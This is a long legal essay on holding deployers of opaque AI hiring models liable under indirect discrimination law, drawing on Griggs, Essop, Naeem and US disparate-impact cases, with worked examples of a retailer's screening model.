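# Holding AI deployers liable for harms nobody can explain

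## Liability for an outcome without an explanation of it

Indirect discrimination is a legal wrong defined by its effect. An employer, lender or landlord commits it by applying a rule to everyone that disadvantages people of one race, sex, age or other protected group, if the organisation cannot justify using the rule. US lawyers call it disparate impact. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to disadvantage the group or was careless about it. Courts and legislatures developed the doctrine for practices such as written tests, height requirements and shift patterns. It now matters for artificial intelligence because organisations have begun to use AI systems to make decisions about people, and the builders of these systems can measure the results far better than they can explain them.

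Suppose a retailer uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to screen applications for jobs in its stores. Such screening has become a routine part of corporate recruitment, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Over a year, the model passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants on to an interview. Nobody at the retailer told the model to consider race. Neither the retailer nor the engineers at the company that sold it the model can explain the gap.

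Researchers have measured similar gaps, though smaller and not always in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings, and the models had to output "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, output "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for white names. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, did so 3.01 points more often for Black names, while a larger Meta model released a few months later showed no reliable gap. The names caused these gaps, since nothing else varied within a pair, but the audit does not explain why. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later rounds of training, which adjust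 a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text, shifted the pattern, but they did not test this.

Such disputes have reached the courts. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed California-law claims in the proposed class action to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated.

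The EU's AI Act calls the seller of the model a *provider* and the retailer a *deployer*. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that builds and uses its own screening tool is both. Indirect discrimination law targets whoever applies a practice to people, which here means the retailer. Workday is a provider, so Mobley's suit also raises the question of how far up the supply chain liability can reach.

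### Four questions about one disparity

It is easy to run together four questions about the retailer's figures:

- **Cause.** Did the model produce the gap, or would it have appeared anyway, for instance because the two groups of applicants differed in experience?
- **Mechanism.** If the model produced the gap, how? Which features of the applications did it respond to, and what inside it turned them into rejections?
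- **Fault.** Did anyone intend the result, or fail to take reasonable care to avoid it?
- **Justification.** Does screening with this model serve a legitimate aim, by means that the law accepts?

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. The audit by Gao and colleagues establishes cause for its artificial candidates but doesn't explain the mechanism. Fault and justification are also separate questions. An employer can take every precaution and still end up with a test that measures nothing useful for the job, or find a good test by luck despite being careless.

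### Why the provider may have no explanation to give

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns the text of an application into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and the models that Gao and colleagues audited have between 8 billion and 397 billion of them. No programmer chooses their values. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and, over a vast number of examples, adjusts them slightly in whichever direction would have made the output less wrong. The resulting calculation works, but it contains no written rule such as "prefer candidates with shop experience". Each output depends on an enormous number of parameters, each of which also affects countless other outputs. An engineer can therefore repeat every step of the arithmetic behind a rejection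 and still be unable to state a reason that a manager or a judge could assess.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), an analysis from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that even an AI system's creators, who have the source code, trained parameters and datasets, may find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has so far given only partial answers.

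Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity that keep outsiders from seeing how a decision came about: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. The third is at issue here. Courts can deal with the first two, which are more familiar, by ordering disclosure and hearing expert witnesses. Neither step helps much when even an expert with full disclosure cannot follow the learned calculation. For example, anyone can download the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, but having them does not reveal why the model favoured Black names. A real dispute may well involve all three forms at once, and a provider has an incentive to pass off secrecy as inscrutability.

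### What a claimant has to prove

In negligence, the claimant must identify the standard of care the defendant owed, prove that the defendant fell short of it, and prove that the shortfall caused the damage. The claimant does not formally have to explain the mechanism, but someone who cannot say what went wrong inside a system will often struggle to identify the careless step that caused it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Even assuming a cooperative defendant who hands over documents, training data and logs, they concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. Product liability and strict liability do not require proof of fault, but both have limits. Product liability requires proof of a defect, which opacity can also hide. Strict liability requires only proof that the relevant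 risk materialised, but the law generally reserves it for dangerous objects and activities.

A rejected applicant could try to avoid having to explain the model's inner workings by arguing that the retailer was careless in never checking the model's results by race. That argument might succeed against this retailer, but it would fail against one that ran the usual checks and kept using the model, however large the racial gap in the results.

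Claims of intentional discrimination depend on the reason for the treatment. Section 13 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* defines *direct discrimination* as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. It gives employers a general defence of justification only for age. The US counterpart, disparate treatment, requires proof of discriminatory intent, and the retailer's managers had none. UK law is slightly easier on claimants, who need not show a hostile motive. If swapping the name on an application changes the outcome, a claimant can at least argue that race was the reason. But a name is an imperfect stand-in for race, and a trained model may be responding to many small things (a school, a postcode, a turn of phrase), each innocent on its own. An overall gap in selection rates does not show whether the model responded to race or to a combination of such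 details.

*Indirect discrimination*, by contrast, concerns an employer who treats everyone alike. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) give the example of a woman who leaves her job because her employer insists on a shift pattern that conflicts with caring for her children. The same rule applies to men, but it disadvantages women as a group because they are more likely to be responsible for childcare. It is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Section 19 of the Act divides indirect discrimination into four elements. It calls the challenged rule or system a "provision, criterion or practice", shortened here to *practice*.

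1. The defendant applies the practice, or would apply it, to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic as well as to those who do. The retailer screens everybody.
2. The practice puts, or would put, people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Here the figures are 20 in 100 against 30 in 100.
3. It puts, or would put, the claimant at that disadvantage. The model rejected this applicant too.
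4. The defendant cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Since January 2024 section 19A has also protected people outside the group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage. None of the four elements includes motive, carelessness or an explanation, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), as published by Employment Cases Update, that a claimant need not supply an explanation. The last element matters for opaque systems because it is met when the defendant "cannot show" that the practice is justified. If nobody can establish whether it is justified, the defendant loses.

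| Claim | Cause | Mechanism | Fault | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Claimant proves it | Not an element, but often needed to prove the rest | Claimant proves it | No separate question: reasonable conduct is part of fault |
| Intentional or direct discrimination | Claimant proves that the characteristic was the reason for the treatment | Needed only as far as it shows the reason | US claimant proves intent; UK claimant need not show a hostile motive | Mostly no defence; UK law makes an exception for age |
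| Indirect discrimination | Claimant proves it | Not needed | Not needed | Defendant proves it |

A claimant alleging indirect discrimination has to prove only that the practice caused the disparity. This is still not strict liability, because a deployer with a good enough reason for the practice is not liable, even if the practice did cause the disparity.

### From Griggs to the Equality Act

The doctrine goes back to a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers there only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs anywhere else in the plant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against job discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day the company began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma.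 It later let existing workers without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

Both requirements kept out far more Black workers than white. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same tests. The lower courts nevertheless found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the company could point out that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training.

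In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the employer had not intended to discriminate, but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The employer therefore had to show that its requirements were related to the jobs, and it could not. It had not meaningfully studied whether they were, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work well and win promotion.

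In *Griggs*, the Court removed the need to prove intent, but it did not decide whether a claimant could win without explaining what caused the disparity, because the cause was plain enough. The Court traced the racial gap to the inferior education that Black people had long received in segregated schools. A language model that rejects one group more often, for reasons nobody can find, is a harder case.

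A similar test appeared in British statute four years later. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 covered requirements that a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than men could comply with, and the Race Relations Act 1976 used essentially the same formula. EU law also recognised the idea, and a 1997 directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases gave it its first definition in EU legislation. The EU's Race Directive of 2000 widened the definition to any practice that "would put" a racial or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Britain adopted that version for some fields in 2003 and, with the 2010 Act, for nearly all protected characteristics.

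The US Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, partly to overturn a 1989 Supreme Court ruling that had left the burden of persuasion on the claimant throughout. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the doctrine in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that Title VII covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. If courts adopted that reading, the last two rows of the table would differ much less.

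### The stages of a claim

The Office of Legal Counsel describes a US claim as a three-step sequence, in which the burden of proof passes from the claimant to the employer and back. UK law divides the work differently but covers most of the same ground. Taken apart more finely, and applied to the retailer, the sequence has seven stages:

1. **Name the practice.** The claimant identifies what did the damage: the model, a cut-off score, or the screening process as a whole.
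2. **Prove the disparity.** The claimant shows, usually with statistics, that the protected group fares worse.
3. **Prove the causal link.** The claimant shows that the practice produces the disparity, as opposed to, say, where the retailer advertises its jobs.
4. **Shift the burden.** From here the deployer must prove its case or lose.
5. **Justify.** In the UK the retailer must show a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In the US it must show that the screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
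6. **Look for alternatives.** A US claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. UK tribunals consider alternatives when they decide whether the practice is proportionate.
7. **Compensate.** A court that finds for the claimant must get from a difference between groups to what this particular applicant lost, even though some of the people the model rejected would not have got the job anyway.

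## Why the claimant need not explain the disadvantage

A dispute about a promotion test settled this point in UK law. From 2007 to 2013 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff seeking promotion to certain management grades to pass a Core Skills Assessment. *Essop & Others v Home Office landmark indirect race and age discrimination* (2019), published by Garden Court Chambers, the chambers of the claimants' barrister, describes it as an online test that was at first combined with a role play. Candidates took the same test whatever post they wanted, and only those who passed could take a second test of the skills for their particular post.

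The Home Office commissioned a firm of occupational psychologists, Pearn Kandola, to study the results. In 2010 the firm reported that minority-ethnic and older candidates passed less often than white and younger ones. A second firm confirmed the finding in 2011, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Home Office (UK Border Agency) v Essop & Ors* (2015), as published by Employment Cases Update. The minority-ethnic pass rate was 40.3% of the white rate, so if 50 in every 100 white candidates had passed, about 20 in every 100 minority-ethnic candidates would have. The pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Each gap had a 0.1% likelihood of arising by chance.

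Neither firm could explain the disadvantage. Many minority-ethnic and older candidates passed, and many young white candidates failed. Forty-nine current and former staff who had failed, led by Mr Essop, took the Home Office to an employment tribunal. Mr Essop was an immigration officer who had worked there since 1995.

### Four courts, three reversals

The Home Office argued that it did not have to justify the test until the claimants proved why their groups did worse. It had already lost this argument in an earlier case about the same test, which a technology officer named Graham Dean won in 2012.

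This time Employment Judge Baron agreed with the Home Office. Baron defined the disadvantage as a greater likelihood of failing, so each claimant had to show that this likelihood accounted for their own result. Baron gave the example of a test that required good spoken English and so disadvantaged minority-ethnic candidates as a group. If a fluent speaker from that group failed and could still sue, they would benefit from a "statistical fluke".

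Mr Justice Langstaff, president of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, reversed the decision in 2014. He held that the Equality Act requires proof that the group and the claimant suffered a disadvantage, but not proof of why they did. Sometimes neither side can identify which feature of a process causes the disadvantage. If a court demanded an explanation in such a case, the claimant could not provide one, and the employer could keep using the process without any legal constraint.

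The Court of Appeal restored the requirement in 2015, and the Supreme Court removed it for good in April 2017. *Supreme Court clarifies indirect discrimination test (UK)* (Lee, 2017) points out that each appeal court had reversed the one below.

### The case for demanding a reason

Section 19 of the Act requires the practice to put the claimant at "that disadvantage", meaning the one the group suffers. Naomi Ellenbogen, counsel for the Home Office, illustrated the difficulty with the example of an employer who insists on full-time work, which disadvantages women as a group because of childcare. A mother who cannot work full time because of her children suffers that disadvantage. A woman who objects because she wants to play golf on Friday afternoons does not, even though the rule inconveniences her.

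We can tell the mother from the golfer only because we know why the rule disadvantages women. Without that knowledge, a court cannot tell which of the two a particular claimant resembles. In the Home Office case, failing the test did not show that a candidate had faced whatever obstacle held the group back, since many people outside the group also failed.

Sir Colin Rimer, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, accepted this argument and went further. He thought it "conceptually impossible" to prove that a practice disadvantages a group without also showing why. But he recognised that claimants would probably never find the reason, and that unlawful discrimination might then continue. He therefore allowed each claimant to offer the statistics as evidence of having suffered the group's disadvantage. He accepted that this evidence might be enough to require the Home Office to prove that the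 claimant had not suffered it.

Hosking (2017), in *Indirect discrimination goes back to its roots*, concluded that under this ruling a case like Essop's would never reach the question of justification. That seems too strong, given the opening that Rimer left, but the opening is hard to reconcile with his own rule. If a report that gives no reason can prove the claimant's case, the claimant can win without giving a reason.

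The claim of conceptual impossibility drew the sharpest criticism. Khaitan (2016), in *Indirect Discrimination Law*, objected that the court had added a burden of explanation to the existing burden of proving causation. *Giving up on (indirect) Discrimination Law* (2017), Khaitan's post on Oxford University Press's blog, develops the point with two examples. An aspirin cures a headache whether or not the person who takes it can explain how. Asbestos is known to cause the cancer mesothelioma, although scientists cannot fully explain how. The post also misreads the 0.1% figure as making it 99.9% certain that some explanation existed. The figure is how often so large a gap would appear if both groups were equally likely to pass. This error does not affect the distinction between cause and explanation.

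However, the aspirin example does not resolve the golfer example. I can know that aspirin relieves headaches in general without knowing that it relieved mine this morning, which might have gone away by itself. So Rimer still had an argument about the individual, even though he was wrong about the group.

Sandra Fredman answered that argument in *The Reason Why*, written before the Supreme Court ruled. Fredman argued that every minority-ethnic candidate faced a higher risk of failing, even though only some of them failed. If a fluent speaker fails a test of spoken English, something may be wrong with the test, and it makes sense to ask the employer to justify it. Fredman also noted that the EU's Race Directive, which the Act was meant to implement, does not require separate proof that the individual suffered the disadvantage.

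### Lady Hale's answer

Lady Hale gave the only judgment in the Supreme Court, and the other four justices agreed with it. In the text published by Employment Cases Update, she identifies six features that the definitions of indirect discrimination have shared since 1975:

1. None of them expressly requires the claimant to explain why a practice disadvantages a group. The reason is often obvious: women are shorter than men on average, so a high minimum height excludes more of them. But women have also achieved lower chess grades than men on average, and there is no generally accepted explanation for that. An employer who required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.
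2. Direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the treatment. Indirect discrimination requires one between the practice and the disadvantage.
3. A group may find a practice harder to satisfy for many kinds of reason, including biology, social expectations, working traditions and other rules of the same employer. The reason does not have to be unlawful or within the employer's control.
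4. The practice need not disadvantage every member of the group. It made no difference that some minority-ethnic and older candidates had passed. If all of them had failed, the case would have come closer to direct discrimination, with the test standing in for race or age.
5. Claimants commonly prove the disadvantage with statistics, although "a correlation is not the same as a causal link".
6. The employer can always try to justify the practice. There is "no shame in it", Lady Hale wrote, and a wise employer will monitor the effects of its practices and look for ways to remove a disparity.

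In the chess example, the rule excludes anyone below the required grade, but nobody knows why more women than men fall below it. Rimer had not distinguished how the rule excludes people from why it excludes more women. A claimant has to prove only that the rule excludes more women.

The remaining question was what "that disadvantage" meant. Baron and Rimer had defined the disadvantage as a greater likelihood of failing, which made it hard to say what an individual would have to prove. Lady Hale defined it as failure itself. The group is more likely to suffer it, and a claimant who has failed has suffered it. Similarly, women as a group are more likely to fall short of a height requirement, and a woman who does has suffered that disadvantage. She thought any other approach would deprive indirect discrimination of much of its content.

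Lady Hale still allowed an employer to defeat a claim like the golfer's by proving that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as turning up late for the test. But when nobody knows why the group does worse, the employer now bears the uncertainty, and a candidate who sat the whole test and failed no longer loses because the reason is unknown.

### What the claimant still has to prove

Under the ruling, a claimant need not explain why a practice causes a disadvantage, but must still prove that it does. Lady Hale said the "essential element is a causal connection" between the practice and the disadvantage suffered by both the group and the individual. Knowing the reason may make the connection easier to prove, but she treated this as a matter of evidence, not a legal requirement.

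Commentators have not always distinguished correlation from causation. Lowenthal (2017), in the paper *Essop v Home Office*, welcomed the judgment and took it to mean that claimants can prove their case "from evidence of mere correlation". Lady Hale's fifth feature suggests otherwise. The claimant has to prove that the practice causes the disadvantage, and statistics can persuade a court of this, but not if the correlation has another obvious explanation. The difference mattered little in Essop, because the Home Office's own rules linked the practice to the disadvantage by barring candidates who failed from promotion.

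Lady Hale also explained that the relevant kind of cause is a "but for" cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened. When an employer insists on full-time work and women do most of the childcare, both facts are "but for" causes of the resulting disadvantage. Women would not lose out if the employer allowed part-time work, and they would not lose out as a group if men did half the childcare. She took another example from an earlier case, *Homer*, in which a police employer's requirement for a law degree disadvantaged older staff only in combination with the normal retirement age.

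An employer therefore cannot disprove causation by arguing that the background reason is the real cause, because even if that reason is genuine, the practice is still a cause too. Suppose the retailer's model rejects more Black applicants because it favours long, unbroken work histories, which fewer Black applicants have because earlier employers discriminated against them. The retailer did not create that inequality, but if the gap in interviews closed when it stopped using the model, then the model was a cause of the gap.

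### Naeem: a known reason with no link to religion

In the same judgment, the court decided a second appeal, Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice, in which everybody knew the reason for the disadvantage. Mr Naeem was an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. Until 2002 the Prison Service engaged Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaried posts. Naeem became a salaried employee in 2004. Pay rose with length of service, and when he joined it took 17 years to get from the bottom of the pay scale to the top. On 1 April 2011 the average basic pay of Muslim chaplains was £31,847, against £33,811 for Christian chaplains. A Christian who had started on the same day as Naeem, with the same appraisals, would have earned the same.

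In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill had ruled against Naeem. He thought the only material cause of the pay gap was that the Muslim chaplains had started later, which reflected the earlier lack of demand for their services and nothing peculiar to them as Muslims. *The Reason Why* quotes the policy behind this view, which is that it is not always easy to prove that a pay practice is justified, and employers should not have to try "unless there is in truth an element of discrimination". This is probably the best argument for requiring claimants to explain the disadvantage. A large employer that looks hard enough will find gaps between groups in many of its practices. Some will have innocent explanations, and defending each one costs money.

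Lady Hale replied that the same could be said of almost any reason. Looking after children is not peculiar to womanhood, since some women do it and some do not, yet the courts had accepted that pay based on length of service can disadvantage women who take career breaks. She also held that the comparison had to cover all the chaplains on the pay scale, including those hired before 2002. On that basis the scale put Muslims at a disadvantage, and the Prison Service had to justify the scale.

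Naeem lost because the Prison Service justified its pay scale. The employment tribunal had found that the Prison Service was moving to a shorter scale, that government pay restraint had stalled the change, and that his disadvantage was no more than an orderly transition required. It had also found that a new chaplain needed at most six years to reach the standard for top pay. The appeal tribunal had suggested ways to close the gap sooner, such as backdating his service. Lady Hale agreed that tribunals should consider alternatives that are obvious or that someone suggests, but this was a question of fact, which the Supreme Court could not reopen.

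Frank Cranmer, in Law & Religion UK's *Lady Hale on indirect discrimination*, could not decide whether Naeem had just been unlucky. Most published comment was less doubtful about the ruling. *Concept of indirect discrimination restored* (Howard, 2017) welcomed it. Howard had argued earlier that the Court of Appeal's test was much stricter than that of the EU's Court of Justice. Peter Vas Nunes, a Dutch lawyer who commented alongside Lee, was surprised that the question had caused any trouble and expected that a Dutch court would have gone straight to justification. Lee was less enthusiastic about the practical result, which makes claims easier to bring and is "not particularly helpful for employers".

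Robin Allen and Anna Beale, two barristers whom Cranmer cites, regretted that the ruling did not overrule two earlier equal-pay cases. In those cases the Court of Appeal had let an employer avoid having to justify a pay gap between women and men by proving that the gap had nothing to do with sex. Allen and Beale saw no logical reason to treat sex differently from race on this point. While those cases stood, an employer who used an AI system to set pay could still try that argument against a woman's equal-pay claim.

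### What became of the Essop claims

The 49 claims went back to the employment tribunal in London, which still had to decide whether the Home Office could justify the test. According to Garden Court Chambers, the Home Office continued to defend the test with thousands of documents and evidence from several psychologists. Then, on the last working day before the hearing in February 2019, it disclosed an internal report from 2013 by an equality expert it had commissioned. The expert had found that the Home Office had never validated the test by studying whether it picked out the most effective candidates for these grades.

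The Home Office settled for £1,078,000 on the third day, during the cross-examination of its main human resources witness. The civil service union Prospect, in *Seven-year legal battle brings discrimination victory for dozens of civil servants*, put the payment at £22,000 each, which matches the total for 49 people. The Home Office did not admit liability, as Civil Service World also reported. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the Home Office could have justified the test against these claimants. The tribunal in Dean's case had decided that question, finding no correlation between the skills tested and those the job required.

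By 2019 nobody had yet explained the gap in pass rates. The details of the hearing come from the claimants' side, but they suggest that the Home Office's real problem was its lack of good evidence that people who passed the test made better managers. It could have collected that evidence at any time without knowing why the groups scored differently.

### From a promotion test to an opaque model

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) applies the ruling unchanged to algorithms, and most of the reasoning also applies to the retailer's model. The retailer cannot defeat a rejected applicant's claim by saying that the provider can't explain the gap either, or that the gap began with unequal schooling. After Naeem, it also cannot object that the details the model responds to are not unique to Black people.

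With a language model, part of what nobody knows lies inside the practice itself. In the Home Office case, people could at least read the questions in the Core Skills Assessment, and most of the background reasons Lady Hale gave lay outside the practice, in bodies, families and working traditions. I can find nothing in her reasoning that depends on this difference. She relied on the fact that the statute does not require an explanation, and Langstaff had expressly considered a process whose harmful feature nobody could identify.

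Because nobody can tell whether the model responds to race itself, it is also unclear whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. The two are mutually exclusive in UK law, so an applicant who cannot see inside the model would be wise to plead both.

The larger difference is in how organisations use AI scores. Everyone who failed the Core Skills Assessment lost eligibility for promotion because they failed it. The same is true if the retailer's software automatically rejects every applicant below a cut-off, and much the same is true if recruiters see only the applicants whom the model has shortlisted. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dealt with a similar shortlist in *Mrs Elizabeth Ryan v South West Ambulance Services NHS Trust* (2020). An ambulance trust filled two management posts from a "talent pool", so staff outside the pool could not compete for them, whatever had kept them out.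 The pool contained one in 34 of the trust's staff under 55 but only one in 73 of those aged 55 to 70. The trust suggested that older staff were winding down and less interested in promotion. The employment tribunal rejected this argument, citing Lady Hale's point that the reason for a disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control.

Now suppose the retailer's recruiters read every application and see the model's score beside it. They interview 20 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants. If the score had been hidden, they would have interviewed 24 Black applicants and 30 white applicants. The score then accounts for four points of the ten-point gap, and the other six come from the recruiters or from differences between the applicants. At least four Black applicants lost an interview because of the score, but most of the 80 who were turned down may have been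 turned down without it too. If the recruiters would have chosen the same people without the score, it caused none of the gap, even if Black applicants scored much lower.

But a human reviewer does not automatically protect the deployer. *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes a challenge to police use of facial recognition. The police relied on an officer to check the system's matches, but the Court of Appeal doubted that this check would remedy discrimination, since "human beings can also make mistakes". The case concerned a public body's duty to investigate the risk of discrimination, so it does not decide when a score causes a rejection. Under Lady Hale's test, a score that recruiters usually follow is a cause of every rejection they would not otherwise have made. An applicant can try to prove this by comparing decisions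 made with and without the score, and does not need to know how the model produced the score.

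## Naming the practice when the system cannot be taken apart

Even a claimant who need not explain why a gap between groups exists has to name the practice that caused it. The Essop claimants could do this easily. They never learned why the Core Skills Assessment held their groups back, but they could point to the requirement to pass it. A job applicant rejected by an AI system often cannot identify the practice so easily. The retailer's software might extract facts from an application, compute a score with a neural network, compare the score with a cut-off and send those who pass to a recruiter. Any of these steps, or several together, may produce the racial gap.

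UK tribunals read "provision, criterion or practice" broadly, as they did with the ambulance trust's "talent pool". US courts are stricter, and their rule comes from a case in which the employer used no test.

### From Watson to the 1991 Act

Clara Watson, a Black employee of a bank in Fort Worth, Texas, applied for four promotions in the early 1980s, and the bank gave each one to a white colleague. White supervisors chose the candidate they thought best, without formal criteria. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate impact law covers subjective judgments like these as well as tests and diplomas. Otherwise an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to its test. But Justice O'Connor, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, feared that employers would adopt quotas if any statistical imbalance could make them liable.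 She therefore made claimants responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific employment practices" behind a disparity and proving that those practices caused it.

A majority adopted this rule a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Salmon canneries in Alaska employed mostly Filipino and Alaska Native workers on the canning line and mostly white workers in better-paid jobs. The cannery workers blamed several practices at once, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring and separate hiring channels. The Court required them to show that each practice they challenged had a significant disparate impact. It thought this fair because claimants can obtain the employer's records before trial.

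When Congress reversed parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991, it kept the duty to name a specific practice but added an exception, now 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i). A claimant must normally show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. But if the claimant proves that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may analyse the whole process as one practice.

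The exception is part of Title VII, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Congress did not add it to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. The older police officers in that case lost because they objected to a pay plan in general without identifying a specific part of it that hurt them. So if an opaque model rejects both older applicants and Black applicants, the exception is available only for the race claim.

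Housing law has no such exception either. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit complained that the state approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Justice Kennedy added a "robust causality requirement", under which a statistical claim fails unless the claimant can point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The nonprofit lost when the case returned to the trial court, because it had challenged the way the department used its discretion, which the judge did not consider a specific policy.

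Kennedy's stated aim in using the word "robust" was to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, which need not mean that claimants must show a mechanism. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a model's score has a policy the claimant can point to, even if nobody understands the score. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would require much more of claimants, because it would confine Title VII to practices that suggest likely intent.

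### Does a neural network fall within the exception?

The 1991 Act directs courts to interpret the exception using a single piece of legislative history, a short memorandum in the Congressional Record. Its example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together the two rules would have excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Because both were meant to measure strength, a court can treat them as one practice.

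Courts have since applied the exception mainly to human judgment that left few records. In *McClain v. Lufkin Industries* (2008), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a Texas manufacturer whose managers decided promotions subjectively. In *Chin v. Port Authority* (2012), the Second Circuit let Asian American police officers challenge a multistep promotion process as a single practice. But in *Davis v. Cintas* (2013), the Sixth Circuit rejected a woman's claim against a company with a structured hiring system because she had challenged the whole system without isolating the part responsible.

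No appeals court appears to have applied the exception to a neural network yet. Whether it applies would depend on what counts as an "element", and nobody can sort a model's billions of parameters into those that produce the racial gap and those that do useful work. But a claimant shouldn't need the exception, because a model that turns an application into one score is much like a single test, and nobody in *Griggs* had to say which questions on the aptitude tests Black workers got wrong.

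The exception matters more if a court treats each detail the model uses as a separate practice. Suppose that, in the retailer's applications, employment dates and postcodes carry much the same information about race. Engineers rerun the applications without the dates, and the ten-point gap remains because the model relies on the postcodes. The gap also remains when they remove only the postcodes. When they remove both, it falls to three points. The two details together cause seven points of the gap, but removing one at a time doesn't reveal this. A claimant who had to prove that each detail causes a disparity would therefore lose on both. This is the best case for the exception, because a trained network can pick up the same information from hundreds of overlapping details.

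The argument that the system cannot be taken apart is weaker for the steps around the model. Software can record the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's decision for every applicant, so an analyst can see at which step the groups diverge. This makes an AI hiring process easier to take apart than a supervisor's hunch. A claimant has a better argument if the retailer kept no scores, or if recruiters blended the score with everything else in the file. Even then, an experiment that hid the score from some recruiters might isolate its effect. The claimant must also prove that separation is impossible, which is hard to do before the retailer discloses how the system works.

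### Five candidates for the practice

Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply to the retailer. Its software rejects everyone who scores below 70, which leaves 26 Black and 40 white applicants. Recruiters then interview 20 of the 26 and 30 of the 40. The claimant could name at least five different practices:

| Practice | What the claimant compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use the tool | Interviews with the tool and interviews without it | Nobody may know what the retailer would have done otherwise |
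| The model | The scores of Black and white applicants for the same jobs | The groups may differ in experience |
| One detail the model reads, such as gaps in employment | Scores for the same applications with and without that detail | The claimant must first guess what the model responds to |
| The cut-off | 26 in 100 and 40 in 100 | The retailer may have chosen it without the provider |
| The whole process | 20 in 100 and 30 in 100 | A US claimant must prove that the steps cannot be separated |

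A US court would probably not accept the whole process as the challenged practice here. The records show that recruiters interviewed 77% of the Black applicants who reached them and 75% of the white ones, so the disparity arose earlier.

The cut-off gives the simplest proof and may also suggest a remedy. If 54 Black and 60 white applicants score at least 60, the retailer could close more than half of the 14-point gap at this step by lowering the cut-off to 60.

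Naming an early step also prevents the employer from using its final totals as a defense. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test. The agency then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue over it, because the Act protects individuals and they had lost their chance at promotion.

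If the claimant names the decision to use the tool as the practice, the retailer can answer that its recruiters were worse. Without the tool, they might have interviewed 30 white and 16 Black applicants. That comparison matters for deciding what to do next, but I doubt it should defeat the claim. Duke Power's tests replaced a policy of outright segregation, and the Court in *Griggs* did not excuse them for being an improvement.

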